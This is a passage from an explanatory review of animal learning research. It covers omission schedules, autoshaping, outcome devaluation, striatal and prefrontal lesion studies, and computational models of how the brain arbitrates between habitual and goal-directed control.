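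A more serious challenge, concerning the size of the effect, came in 2006, when Federico Sanabria and colleagues ran a similar omission schedule and their pigeons' pecking fell sharply. According to Lesaint and colleagues, the remaining pecking did not differ significantly from that seen after ordinary extinction, when food no longer follows the light. If so, the grain that still followed the light on peck-free trials did little or nothing to keep the birds pecking. This would remove much of the reason for a Pavlovian explanation, although failing to detect a difference is weaker evidence than showing that none exists.

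It is unclear why the two sets of pigeons behaved so differently. In the later experiment the light stayed on for a fixed time after a peck, whereas in Williams and Williams's experiment it went out. This difference alone probably does not explain the results, because Schwartz also left the light on and still saw pecks on at least half of trials. The birds' earlier training also differed. Lesaint and colleagues suggest that the pigeons themselves differed, with some more drawn to signals than others. Their model can reproduce both results if the weight of the Pavlovian-like system is high in one group and low in the other. But they set the weights by hand to fit the data, so the model shows only that the explanation could work.

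Results also vary among other species. According to Lesaint and colleagues, rats and rabbits also keep responding on omission schedules. Poling and Poling (1978), in *Automaintenance in guinea pigs*, found that guinea pigs reliably touched a lever that came out before food, but touched it far less when doing so retracted the lever and canceled the food.

Pigeons peck less when pecking cancels their food, switch to a key that doesn't cancel it if they can, and nearly stop under some conditions, so the early description of them as unable to help pecking was too strong. But reward for pecking can't explain why pigeons on an omission schedule start pecking, or why Schwartz's birds kept losing half their food. Those findings show that a signal of food can make a pigeon peck even when pecking loses it food. They don't establish how much food a typical pigeon will lose, and the experiments don't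 support a model that predicts one fixed rate of pecking.

### Chicks that had never pecked for food

All of these pigeons were adults that had pecked up grain all their lives. The light may therefore have brought back an old, much-rewarded action more than it triggered an innate response. Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, tested this possibility with 20 chicks that had never been able to approach or peck at food. From the third day after hatching, the researchers fed and watered the chicks by hand in the dark.

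In training, one of two colored keys lit up for six seconds. If the chick had not touched the key, Woodruff and Starr then lifted it out of the box and put a little dry mash in its beak. Other chicks got water or sand in the same way. Two other groups got food or water at times unrelated to the lights.

The four chicks with a signal for food first touched the key after 11 to 21 pairings. By the fifth session, they touched it on 20 to 90 percent of trials and lost a meal each time. The sand chicks never touched their signal. Chicks whose food came at random times never touched a key either, while chicks whose water came at random times touched one briefly and then mostly stopped.

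The way the chicks touched the key depended on what it signaled. Of the 140 contacts with the food signal, 137 were quick pecks with the beak open, which is how chicks take grain. Of the 147 contacts with the water signal, 142 were slow movements of the neck followed by scooping or nibbling, which is how they drink. The water chicks had grown weak by the fourth session, so Woodruff and Starr let them eat mash freely in their home boxes. When these chicks began responding to the key, they had practiced pecking but had never drunk for themselves, yet they made drinking movements.

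It is also unlikely that accidental reward gradually shaped the behavior, with food after each approach teaching the chick to come closer next time. Before its first contact with the key, no chick had more than four trials on which it approached without touching and was then fed. Four of the eight chicks in the two signal groups approached and touched the key the first time they responded to it.

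These results add to the doubts about stimulus substitution. Food in the beak made the chicks swallow and fidget, and they pecked only at the light. Woodruff and Starr concluded that the taste or feel of food prepares an innate pattern of movements and that learning determines which object sets it off. The groups were small, and the person who classified the movements also delivered the food or water, so they knew which one each chick was getting. But the two patterns differed so much that the observer's expectations probably can't explain the difference.

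### Food that runs away

In autoshaping, a bird can lose food without seeing it move away. *An approach through the looking-glass* (Hershberger, 1986) describes an alley in which chicks made visible food move away by walking toward it. Hershberger did the experiment for his 1962 doctorate, before anyone had reported autoshaping.

Photocells tracked each chick along the alley, and a motor moved the food cup in the same direction. For 20 chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did, so walking 10 centimeters toward the food widened the gap by 10 centimeters, and walking 10 centimeters away narrowed it by the same amount. For the other 20, the cup moved half as far as the chick, so they could reach it by walking farther than usual toward it. In each group, half the chicks saw only the cup move, and the rest saw all their visible surroundings move with it.

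The chicks were four days old and hungry when training began, and had already learned to eat from the cup. Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the food in each trial. Hershberger then switched off the motor and gave them ten trials in a normal alley.

| How far the cup moved | What moved | Reached the food in the moving alley | Reached the food in the normal alley |
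|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as far as the chick | Cup and surroundings | 22% of trials | 97% |
| Twice as far as the chick | Cup only | 35% | 100% |
| Half as far as the chick | Cup and surroundings | 94% | 96% |
| Half as far as the chick | Cup only | 99% | 100% |

The control chicks coped well with a moving cup, so movement alone was not the problem. Chicks that had to walk away from the food mostly chased it down the alley. Five of the ten whose surroundings also moved never mastered the nearest starting point, less than 8 centimeters from the cup. Those five averaged about one success in ten trials.

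One chick in that group, No. 3, did much better, failing on only 6 of its last 60 trials, but its success depended on keeping the food out of sight until the chick reached it. It stood sideways in the alley with its head up, apparently looking at a piece of shiny tape on the wall above the cup. It sidestepped until the tape was in front of it, then lowered its head and ate. When it lowered its head too soon, it saw the cup and chased it away as the other chicks did, though it gave up sooner.

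The chicks for which only the cup moved got worse with practice. They first learned to walk to the tape, which marked the place where chick and cup would meet, and to turn and eat there. As they became more proficient, they started to turn toward the cup too early, and then chased it. Some walked away from the cup, pecking at the wall, then whirled around and lunged at it with their wings flapping. The Brelands' pigs had similarly carried coins properly before they began to root at them.

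Later researchers, including Lesaint and colleagues, have cited the experiment as a conflict between Pavlovian and instrumental control. Hershberger instead held that an animal chooses what it wants to see, in this case the food looming larger, and that its legs automatically correct any difference between that and what it does see. In the reversed alley, the chick's correction increased the error, just as a thermostat wired backward heats a room that is already too hot. On this account, the chick failed because it couldn't select its leg movements separately from its goal, not because it had an innate urge to overcome.

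Both explanations predict the chase, and both fit No. 3's looking elsewhere. The chicks that learned the detour and then lost it fit the idea of a conflict somewhat better, and Hershberger thought they were torn between the tape and the cup. Even so, the chicks are weaker evidence for Pavlovian control than the pigeons, because they approached food itself rather than a light that had come to signal it. They were also very young and had little experience of walking, so an older bird might have learned the detour and kept it.

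### Innate responses to danger

Experiments on how animals avoid danger also challenged the idea that they can learn any response equally well. The prevailing explanation of avoidance, O. H. Mowrer's two-factor theory, was that an animal first learns to fear a warning signal, and relief from that fear then rewards whatever action ends it. If so, relief should strengthen a lever press as readily as a jump. *Avoidance learning*, a 2015 review, describes the theory as unable to explain a series of experimental results, and presents Robert Bolles's alternative as one of the most influential.

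Bolles argued that a frightened animal falls back on a few species-specific defense reactions, such as freezing or fleeing, and that it learns to avoid shock very quickly only when the experimenter requires something it was already about to do. A rat should therefore be quick to learn to run from a shock but slow to learn to press a lever. *Safety out of control* (2016) explains that Bolles also thought the reaction depends partly on the surroundings, such as whether the animal can see a way out. *Conditional and unconditional components of aversively motivated freezing, flight and darting* (2022) describes freezing as a way to avoid detection and attack, and sets out a more recent theory that animals switch between defenses as a predator gets nearer.

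This flexibility makes an omission test hard to design. A rat might freeze on one trial and bolt on the next, and a rule that penalized freezing would not cover bolting. The usual avoidance experiment doesn't solve the problem, because when running prevents the shock, fear and the consequences of running both favor running. *Avoidance*, an editorial from 2016, notes that such avoidance is difficult to distinguish from a fear response. Pressing a lever is better evidence that the animal has learned to avoid the shock, but then the experiment no longer tests an innate response.

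Suppose an experimenter does settle on freezing, and shocks the rat after the warning light only if it freezes. A rat that could control its freezing would never be shocked. In the food version, a pigeon's pecks weaken the light as a signal of food, but here a rat's freezing brings on the shock, which makes the light a better signal of danger and should make the rat freeze more. If the rat doesn't freeze, no shock comes and the light becomes a weaker signal. A rat might therefore freeze on nearly every trial or stop altogether. Stopping would not show that it had learned the rule, since its fear of the light might just have faded. The experimenter would need a yoked rat that got the same shocks whether it froze or not.

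*Safety out of control* describes a similar result in squirrel monkeys. Shocks made restrained monkeys pull at their restraint, and pulling brought more shocks. They would have received fewer shocks if they had held still, but apparently they could not, because each shock provoked more pulling.

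## 1981–2004: separating habits from goal-directed actions

A pigeon on an omission schedule loses food because it pecks when it should wait, but we can't tell from the experiment whether waiting would have been a habit or a goal-directed action. Around 1980, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson at the University of Cambridge began using outcome devaluation to separate the two in rats.

The first result favored habit. Nelson (2006) recounts in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, a Cardiff doctoral thesis, that in 1980 Adams gave rats five days of lever-press training and then made them ill after they ate the sugar pellets they had been earning. When tested without food, these rats pressed as much as rats that still liked the pellets, as Thorndike's law of effect implies. They pressed less once the lever delivered pellets again, so they had learned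 to dislike the pellets.

Adams and Dickinson (1981) reported the opposite in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. Their hungry rats earned one kind of food by pressing a lever and got another kind free. By Nelson's account, they earned 100 rewards, the first 50 for every press and the rest for about one press in nine. The researchers then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. When the rats could press the lever again but received no food, the first group pressed less than the control group.

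The free food served as a control. Every rat had come to dislike one food, and a later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The groups differed only in whether the disliked food was the one they had earned by pressing the lever. The rats must therefore have learned which food the lever gave, and they used that knowledge as soon as the food lost its value.

### When pressing becomes a habit

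In 1982 Adams tested whether longer training would make the same action insensitive to devaluation. Every press earned a reward, and training ended after 100 rewards for some rats and 500 for others. Half of each group then got lithium chloride after eating the food, while the other half got harmless injections without eating it.

Among rats trained with 100 rewards, those that now disliked the food pressed significantly less in the test than those that still liked it, but among rats trained with 500, the two groups pressed about equally. When the lever delivered food again, the rats that disliked it pressed less than the others, however long they had trained. The rats trained with 500 rewards had therefore acquired the aversion too, but it did not affect their pressing until pressing brought them the food.

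Adams's other experiments, which Nelson also describes, make it doubtful that repetition explains this. In one, the rats pressed as often as the 500-reward group but earned only 100 rewards. They remained sensitive to devaluation if they had trained over two days, but not if the same training took ten. In another, rats that had earned only 100 rewards ignored the devaluation if they had also eaten hundreds of free rewards in the box while the lever was withdrawn. The spacing of the training and the amount of the food eaten in the box both seem to matter.

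The rule for earning food also affects sensitivity to devaluation. On a ratio schedule, food comes after a certain number of presses, so a rat that presses faster earns more. On an interval schedule, a press earns food only after a certain time has passed, so pressing faster gains little. In 1983 Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams compared the two after a brief period in which every press earned food and two further sessions of 30 rewards each. Rats on ratio schedules were sensitive to devaluation and rats on interval schedules were not. Comparisons between matched groups showed that neither the chance that a press earned food nor the time between rewards explained this difference. The effect of the schedule may be why Adams's first rats, trained mostly on an interval schedule, ignored the devaluation after only five days.

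Dickinson's explanation is that an animal stays goal-directed as long as it experiences a correlation between how fast it responds and how much reward it gets. Interval schedules make this correlation weak. Long training can hide it even on a ratio schedule, because a practiced rat presses at a steady rate and so rarely finds out how much reward it would get by pressing faster or slower. Nelson's experiments fit this idea. His rats formed habits as their rates of pressing stabilized, and when he disrupted those rates by changing the schedule or the size of the reward, the rats were sensitive to devaluation despite long training.

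Long training can also make rats slow to adjust when an action begins to delay a reward. In a 1998 experiment by Dickinson and others, rats pressed two levers for pellets and earned either 120 or 360 from each. The experimenters then added free sugar water, and pressing one of the levers delayed it. Rats with less training pressed that lever less than the other, whereas rats with more training pressed both equally. Both levers still earned pellets, so this was a milder test than canceling the only reward. Still, a habit may adapt slowly to an omission schedule, so in a short test it could be mistaken for Pavlovian control.

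Some researchers have failed to reproduce the effect of long training. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, found that goal-directed control appeared to grow with training. It also survived extended training in which every press earned food, whether they devalued the food by illness or by letting the rats eat their fill. Adams had also rewarded every press and devalued the food by illness, so the results conflict. Long training evidently doesn't guarantee a habit in rats, and researchers who later tried to produce habits in people often failed.

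### Two actions for two foods

Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla had already found in 1985 that some actions stay goal-directed. Nelson writes that they taught rats two responses for one reward, giving one response moderate training and the other extensive training. The same rats also learned to poke their noses into a hole for a second reward. After Colwill and Rescorla devalued a reward by pairing it with illness, the moderately and extensively trained responses were equally sensitive to the devaluation. In a 1988 experiment, they found that longer training even seemed to increase this sensitivity.

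Dickinson and colleagues attributed this to the mixture of responses and rewards. A rat that switches between several actions keeps experiencing what each one brings, so it can still detect the correlation between actions and rewards. Drummond and Niv offer two other possibilities. A rat that divides its time between two actions gets half as much practice at each, which would delay habit formation. Alternatively, when two actions have been equally rewarding in the past, their stored values don't favor either one, so the rat has to think about the particular foods to choose between them.

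### Tasting the devalued food

An animal can also ignore devaluation without acting out of habit. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) recounts experiments in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar water in a single session and got lithium chloride immediately afterward. One session is too little training to build much of a habit. Yet the rats pressed less in the later test only if they had drunk the sugar water again in between. They apparently had to taste it and find it unpleasant before its new value could affect their pressing. Balleine and Dickinson call this incentive learning, in which an animal learns an outcome's value through direct experience.

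Changing hunger gave a similar result. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues confirmed in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* that making rats less hungry had no detectable effect on their pressing unless they had previously eaten the pellets while less hungry. A well-fed rat may therefore keep pressing under goal-directed control, because it still plans using the value the pellets had when it was hungry.

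An experimenter who overlooks this could mistake a plan for a habit when the plan relies on an outdated value of the food. Pairing the food with illness repeatedly reduces the risk, because the rat tastes the food again each time. Letting the rat eat its fill of the food it has been working for also reduces the risk.

Rats don't always need to taste the food again, however. In the 1990s Rescorla trained rats to earn pellets with one action and sugar water with another, and then paired one of the foods with illness once. The rats cut back on the action that had earned that food, even though they had not tasted it since the illness. Dolan and Dayan describe another exception. Thirsty rats learned to press for either water or salty water. When they later lacked salt, the rats that had worked for salty water pressed more than the others, although no liquid came. They had previously tasted salty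 water only when they did not need salt.

Balleine and colleagues thought Rescorla's result might depend on how close the action was to the reward. In their earlier experiments, a rat had to press the lever and then push a panel to reach the food. Without re-tasting the food after devaluation, the rats pushed the panel less but did not press the lever less. Rescorla's boxes had no panel, so his levers and chains were one step closer to the food.

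They tested this with a sequence of two actions. Sixteen thirsty rats learned to press a lever and then pull a chain for water, or the reverse. After 15 sessions, the sequence earned sugar water instead for one session. Eight rats got lithium chloride immediately afterward, and the other eight got it six hours later, too late for them to associate it with the drink. The next day, in a test without reward, the two groups performed the first action equally often, but the rats injected immediately performed the second action less. When the sequence earned sugar water again, those rats reduced both actions.

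In a second experiment, all the rats got lithium chloride immediately. Half then drank sugar water again, with the lever and chain removed, and half drank plain water. Rats that had tasted the sugar water again performed the first action less often than those that had not. Both groups performed the second action equally rarely.

One interpretation is that planning works better close to the reward, where there are fewer steps left to consider. Drummond and Niv take this view of a similar experiment with food. Balleine and colleagues favor an explanation involving Pavlovian control, in which the lever or chain used just before the reward becomes a signal for it and so invigorates the action. On this account, illness removes that boost at once, whereas the earlier action depends on what the rat has learned about the drink's worth.

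They cite evidence that a separately trained signal of reward makes rats perform the action nearest the reward more often, but not the one before it. If they are right, an immediate drop in an action after devaluation does not by itself show that the action is goal-directed. The effect of closeness is also less well established than the effect of choice. Daw, Niv and Dayan call the evidence for it "perhaps less persuasive" in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, although their theory accommodates the effect.

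### Taking one controller away

If habits and goal-directed actions come from different controllers, brain damage might remove one and spare the other. Researchers looked for this effect in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions, and in the frontal cortex above it.

In *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) damaged the upper outer part of the striatum in rats. They trained these rats and a control group, which had surgery without the damage, to press a lever for sugar on interval schedules that normally produce habits. They then used lithium chloride to make the sugar unpleasant. Both groups cut their sugar consumption by similar amounts, so they had acquired similar aversions. In a test without sugar, the control rats pressed as much as rats that still liked it, but the rats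 with damage pressed less, so they had learned to press without forming the habit.

Nelson describes a related 2006 experiment in which researchers trained rats for ten days and then put them on an omission schedule, where pressing delayed the reward. Control rats kept pressing, while rats whose dorsolateral striatum had been temporarily silenced with a drug adapted better to the new rule.

Damage to the posterior dorsomedial striatum, at the back of the striatum's upper inner part, has the reverse effect. Rats that would normally be goal-directed ignore both devaluation of the reward and changes in whether pressing produces it. This happens whether the damage comes before or after training.

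The frontal cortex contains a similar pair of regions, the prelimbic cortex and, just below it, the infralimbic cortex. A 2003 experiment at Cardiff compared rats with damage to one region or the other. Each rat earned about 500 rewards from a lever in one box and 50 rewards of a different kind from a lever in another box. Before a test, the rat ate its fill of one of the two rewards.

Devaluing the reward reduced control rats' pressing on the lever that had earned them 50 rewards, but not on the one that had earned them 500. It reduced pressing on neither lever in rats with prelimbic damage, and on both in rats with infralimbic damage. The control rats formed a habit even though they had learned two actions for two rewards, perhaps because they never had both levers in the same box.

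All three groups also went to the food tray less after eating the reward usually delivered there, regardless of how much they had trained or which region was damaged. The control rats did so even though they pressed the overtrained lever as if the food had kept its value. Approach to the tray is largely Pavlovian, so this difference is further evidence that Pavlovian control is separate from both kinds of instrumental control.

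These results form a double dissociation, in which damage to one region makes rats ignore the value of food while damage to its neighbor makes them more responsive to it. If only one kind of damage had changed the rats' behavior, the cause might have been a general impairment in learning or in using what they had learned, but such an impairment can't explain opposite effects.

| Region | Control rats in the comparable test | Rats with the region damaged or silenced | Probable role |
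|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsolateral striatum | Keep pressing after devaluation | Press less | Forming and carrying out habits |
| Dorsomedial striatum | Press less after devaluation | Keep pressing | Learning and using what an action brings |
| Prelimbic cortex | Press less after little training | Keep pressing | Learning what an action brings |
| Infralimbic cortex | Keep pressing after long training | Press less | Letting a habit override a plan |

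The prelimbic cortex seems to have a narrower role than the dorsomedial striatum. Dolan and Dayan report that damaging the prelimbic cortex before training prevents goal-directed control, but damaging it afterward does not. It may therefore help a rat learn what its actions bring but not be needed when the rat later uses that knowledge. In *The role of prelimbic cortex in instrumental conditioning*, Corbit and Balleine (2003) gave rats two levers that earned different foods. Rats with prelimbic damage learned to press the levers, although more slowly at first than controls. However, they were impaired at choosing a lever based on the food it had earned.

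### Controllers in parallel

Rats seem to retain a goal-directed controller even after long training has made lever pressing a habit. Coutureau and Killcross (2003) provided evidence for this in *Inactivation of the infralimbic prefrontal cortex reinstates goal-directed responding in overtrained rats*. They trained rats until pressing would normally be a habit, then inactivated the infralimbic cortex. The rats became sensitive to devaluation again, so they must still have known what outcome pressing produced. Nelson concludes that long training suppresses this knowledge without erasing it.

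Damage to the dorsomedial striatum provides complementary evidence. When damage after training makes a goal-directed rat insensitive to devaluation, the rat keeps pressing, so some basis for habitual pressing must already have existed while its behavior was goal-directed. Both controllers therefore seem to learn at the same time, and each can produce the action when the other is disabled. Damage before training is weaker evidence for this, because the remaining controller might develop differently without the other.

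When two controllers working in parallel favor different actions, the brain needs a way to choose between them, and the lesion experiments don't show how it does this. The infralimbic cortex is an obvious candidate, because Coutureau and Killcross's result suggests that it suppresses goal-directed actions once a habit has formed. But Dolan and Dayan note that it has no known direct connection to the dorsolateral striatum, so any influence on habits there would have to be indirect.

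Later work makes the infralimbic cortex's role less clear. *Inactivation of prelimbic and infralimbic cortex* (2018) reports that silencing the region affects extensively trained actions that are still goal-directed. *The Role Of Infralimbic Cortex In Switching Between An Instrumental Behavior’s Status*, a dissertation from the University of Vermont, describes rats whose response was goal-directed in one setting and habitual in another. Silencing the region turned the goal-directed response into a habit, the opposite of what Coutureau and Killcross had found. The infralimbic cortex may help switch control in either direction, depending on what the animal has learned about the setting.

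Even if the infralimbic cortex does the switching, something must determine when it switches. The behavioral experiments show that factors such as the amount of training, the schedule, the number of actions available and possibly the distance to the reward influence control, but they don't explain why these factors matter. Daw and colleagues took the lesions as evidence that each controller can substitute for the other. In 2005 they proposed that control goes to the controller with the less uncertain estimate of the action's value.

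## From 2005: choosing between habit and planning by uncertainty

Either controller can press a lever without the other, but Daw and colleagues argued in 2005 that each makes better estimates than the other in some circumstances, so the brain should keep both and use whichever is likely to be more accurate at the moment. A rat can't check its estimates against the true value of a lever press, but it can keep track of how much evidence it has. In the model, each controller therefore estimates its own uncertainty along with the value.

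### Two estimates of the same value

Daw and colleagues describe a lever-press experiment as a small tree of situations, or states. In the first state, the rat can press the lever or go to the food tray. Pressing leads to a state in which a pellet lies in the tray, and going to the tray from there leads to a final state in which the rat eats. Going to the tray first ends the trial without food. Rewards are either 1 or 0, and the value of an action is the probability that a reward eventually follows if the rat makes the best choices afterward:

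Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · V(s′)

Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the sum is over all possible next states. If s′ is a final state, V(s′) is the probability of reward there. Otherwise, V(s′) is the value of the best action available in s′.

The goal-directed controller learns the transitions and the rewards and evaluates this formula whenever the rat must choose. If a press delivers a pellet 90 percent of the time and the rat can always collect and eat it, the value of pressing is 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9.

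The habitual controller updates each stored value from the stored value of whatever comes next, so it learns slowly when an action is several steps from the reward. For example, if η = 0.2 in the prediction-error rule and all stored values start at 0, the rat's first lever press delivers a pellet but leaves q(press) at 0, because the next action, going to the tray, still has a stored value of 0. The rat then eats, and the value of going to the tray rises to 0.2. The value of pressing rises only on the second trial, to 0.04. After the first trial, a goal-directed controller already has evidence that pressing brings a pellet and that the rat can eat it, and it can combine the two immediately.

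### Uncertainty and risk

For each action, each controller holds a probability distribution over the values the action might have. The variance of this distribution measures how widely the possible values spread, and so how uncertain the controller is. The arbitration rule compares the two variances:

- If the goal-directed distribution has the smaller variance, Q(s, a) is its mean.
- Otherwise, Q(s, a) is the mean of the habitual distribution.

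For each action, the model uses the more certain of the two estimates, even if it is the lower one, and then chooses between actions with the softmax rule. Daw and colleagues note that it could instead use a weighted average of the two estimates.

Uncertainty in this model means ignorance of the true chance of reward, as distinct from risk, which is the randomness of each reward. Suppose two levers each deliver a reward on half of all presses. A rat has pressed one lever twice and the other 100 times, and half the presses on each have been rewarded. The next press is equally risky on both. But if the rat initially treated every chance of reward as equally likely, the variance of its estimate is now 0.05 for the first lever and about 0.002 for the second.

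Even endless training would not bring the variance to zero, because the odds of reward may change, making old experience gradually less relevant. If the rat counted only its last ten presses, and five of them were rewarded, the variance would stay near 0.02 however long it trained.

Limited data and possible changes in the environment make both controllers uncertain, but they affect the habitual controller more because it learns less from each experience. The goal-directed controller also makes errors because searching every branch of a realistic decision tree would take too much time and memory, so a brain would have to skip some. Daw and colleagues represent these errors as computational noise, which adds uncertainty at each step of the search. The habitual controller only recalls a stored number, which adds almost no uncertainty.

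### When the stored value wins

In the simulations, both controllers started equally uncertain. The goal-directed controller became more certain first because it learned more from each trial, so it governed the lever press early in training. With more trials, both uncertainties leveled off. By then, noise from searching two steps ahead added more uncertainty to the goal-directed controller than less efficient learning added to the habitual one, and pressing became a habit. Going to the tray takes only one step of search, so it stayed goal-directed.

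Daw and colleagues also simulated a rat that could earn two foods with two different actions. Its experience was spread over more states and actions, so it had less recent data about each one. This affected the habitual controller more than the goal-directed one, so pressing stayed goal-directed even after long training.

One set of invented numbers can illustrate all of these results. In this example, each step of search adds 0.003 to the variance. Adding the noise in this way simplifies the model's calculations.

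| Invented example | Goal-directed variance: data + search noise | Habitual variance | Estimate that wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever press, early in training | 0.010 + 0.006 = 0.016 | 0.030 | Goal-directed |
| Lever press, late in training | 0.004 + 0.006 = 0.010 | 0.008 | Habitual |
| Going to the tray, late in training | 0.003 + 0.003 = 0.006 | 0.007 | Goal-directed |
| Lever press, late in training, two actions for two foods | 0.007 + 0.006 = 0.013 | 0.015 | Goal-directed |

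Suppose that a rat with one lever and long training becomes ill after eating the pellets, and that this leaves the variances unchanged. The goal-directed value of pressing falls from 0.9 to 0 because the rat no longer wants the food. The habitual value is still 0.9, and it determines the choice because its variance, 0.008, is lower than the goal-directed variance, 0.010. Going to the tray without pressing is worth 0, so with µ = 5 the rat presses 99 percent of the time. If the goal-directed value had been used instead, both actions would have been worth 0, and the rat would have pressed half the time.

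This rat has learned that the pellets are bad, but the knowledge does not affect its choice. The rule compares only the variances of the two estimates, so a large difference between the estimates themselves does not give control to the one that reflects the illness.

The example also implies that the rat will press the lever and then show little interest in the tray, because going to the tray is still goal-directed. Control rats in the 2003 Cardiff experiment behaved much like this after long training. Daw and colleagues cited this as evidence that closeness to the reward favors planning, but they acknowledged that the fall in tray visits was statistically significant only when the analysis pooled control rats with two brain-damaged groups. If tray approach is largely Pavlovian, the result is also weak evidence about which instrumental controller controlled the rats' behavior.

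Daw and colleagues aimed to reproduce the pattern of results in the rat experiments and did not fit the model to exact response rates. They assumed a level of noise per search step, and that level largely determines when a habit takes over. The model can therefore explain why long training might produce a habit, but it can't predict how much training a rat needs. It could also explain why Garr and colleagues' rats stayed goal-directed despite long training, if their searches were less noisy. That flexibility makes the model hard to refute with training experiments alone. The model also represents behavior as a series of separate choices, with no response rates, so it doesn't obviously explain why interval schedules produce habits sooner than ratio schedules.

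In this model, both controllers choose actions to obtain as much reward as possible. Daw and colleagues contrast this with theories in economics in which impulsive or emotional processes interfere with a rational planner. Drummond and Niv likewise write that neither system is irrational. On this view, animals occasionally press for worthless food because they follow a policy that usually serves them well.

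The model also offers a new explanation of incentive learning. Daw and colleagues suggest that tasting the devalued food again makes the goal-directed controller more certain of a value it has already learned, so that it can control behavior instead of the habitual controller. If so, rats whose habitual controller has been disabled should not need to taste the food again, because the goal-directed controller has no competitor. Balleine and Dickinson propose instead that rats learn the new value by tasting the food, which predicts that these rats would still need to taste it.

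### The time that planning takes

In the 2005 model, both controllers compute a value for every action before the brain compares their uncertainties, so even a rat acting from habit would have to wait for its planner to finish. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011) criticized this feature in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* and proposed that animals plan only when better information is worth the delay. They point to rats in a T-shaped maze, which pause at the junction and look back and forth between the arms. The rats do this much less after long training, as one would expect if they had stopped deliberating.

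In this model, only the habitual controller needs a probability distribution. Keramati and colleagues assume that planning would reveal an action's exact value, and ask how much the animal could gain by knowing it. Call the stored mean value of the best-looking action m₁ and that of the second-best m₂. If the true value of action a turned out to be x, the gain would be:

- m₂ − x, if a is the best-looking action but x is below m₂
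- x − m₁, if a is another action but x is above m₁
- 0 in all other cases, because the animal would make the same choice anyway

The value of perfect information, VPI(a), is the average of this gain over all possible values of x, weighted by their probabilities. The cost of planning is the reward the animal could otherwise have earned in that time. If R̄ is the average reward per second and τ is the number of seconds that planning takes, the animal should plan when

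VPI(a) > R̄ · τ

Otherwise it uses the stored mean. For example, suppose a rat's left lever is equally likely to be worth 0.9 or 0.3, for a mean of 0.6, and its right lever has a mean of 0.5. Learning that the left lever is worth 0.9 would not change the rat's choice, but learning that it is worth 0.3 would make the rat switch and gain 0.2. The value of information is half of that gain, or 0.1. If planning takes one second, the rat should plan if it earns 0.05 per second on average, but not if it earns 0.2. If the right lever were worth only 0.1, planning about the left lever would have no value, because the left lever would be better either way.

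Keramati and colleagues simulated rats that trained for either 40 or 240 trials. After 40 trials, the value of information still exceeded the reward lost by taking time to plan, and devaluation immediately cut the chance of pressing to 50 percent. In the longer training, the rats stopped planning after almost 100 trials, so devaluation at trial 240 had no immediate effect. As the test went on without food, average reward fell, so the rats lost less reward by delaying. The stored values of the two actions also moved closer together, which made information more valuable, and the rats began to plan again. The model predicts that an overtrained rat will keep pressing at first and only later start to hesitate.

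The rule also explains some results on reaction times in people. In one experiment, people learned by trial and error whether to touch a screen when they saw each of two symbols. They took longer to start moving while they were still learning the correct responses than once they knew them. The movement itself took the same time throughout, so Keramati and colleagues doubt that general hesitancy caused the delay. In other experiments, people took longer to respond when they had more options, but practice removed the difference. The model reproduces both the delay and its disappearance with practice, but it predicts that reaction time rises linearly with the number of options, whereas in people it rises logarithmically.

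The weakest part of the model is the assumption that planning reveals the exact value of an action. At the start of a new task, the animal knows nothing about what its actions lead to, so deliberation only wastes time. Keramati and colleagues concede this but expect the period to be brief because the goal-directed controller learns quickly.

### Reliability from recent errors

Keeping a full probability distribution for every action is computationally demanding, which is a problem for a process that is supposed to save effort. *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning* (Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty, 2014) proposed a simpler method, in which the brain relies on each controller according to how well it has recently predicted events.

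For the model-free learner, the relevant error is the reward prediction error δ. *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making*, which adopts the method, gives two formulas:

Ω ← Ω + η(|δ| − Ω)

χ = (δmax − Ω) / δmax

The first keeps a running average, Ω, of the size of recent errors, whether the surprises were good or bad. The second converts Ω into a reliability, χ, which is 1 when there have been no errors and 0 when errors have been as large as possible. If the largest possible error is 1 and Ω and η are both 0.2, reliability is 0.8. An error of 0.9 then raises Ω to 0.34 and lowers reliability to 0.66.

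The model-based learner makes a different kind of error, the state prediction error, when an action leads to an unexpected state. The error is one minus the probability the learner had assigned to the actual next state, so a probability of 0.9 gives an error of 0.1. Lee and colleagues use Bayesian inference to estimate the learner's reliability from its history of these errors.

The two reliabilities then shift the weight P that planning receives:

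P ← P + α(1 − P) − βP

Control shifts toward planning at rate α, which is higher when the model-free learner is unreliable, and toward habit at rate β, which is higher when the model-based learner is unreliable. If α stays at 0.1 and β at 0.3, P settles at 0.25. The value used for choice is P times the model-based value plus (1 − P) times the model-free value. In the devaluation example, this gives 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, so a rat would press somewhat less but not stop. The 2005 model would use only one of the two values. Lee and colleagues also included a bias toward the model-free learner to account for the effort of planning.

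Their shortcut mixes uncertainty with risk. A model-free learner that has accurately learned that a lever gives a reward half the time still makes an error of 0.5 on every press, so its reliability never rises much above 0.5. In the 2005 model, the same learner's variance would be small. An experiment could therefore distinguish the two rules by comparing levers with the same average reward, one steady and the other random.

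*Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2019) extended the model to test whether harder planning problems make people rely more on habit. Its 24 participants made two choices in a row to win colored tokens whose cash value changed from trial to trial. In some blocks, a choice led to its usual destination 90 percent of the time, and in others it led to either of two destinations with equal probability. The second choice had either two or four options.

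In Kim and colleagues' study, people tended to plan more when there were more options, although the researchers had expected four options to overwhelm planning. This fits the 2005 model's explanation of choice tasks, in which more options leave less data for each stored value. But people fell back on model-free learning when the task was both complex and unpredictable, which suggests that planning has a limit that an arbitration rule must include.

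### Mental effort and stakes

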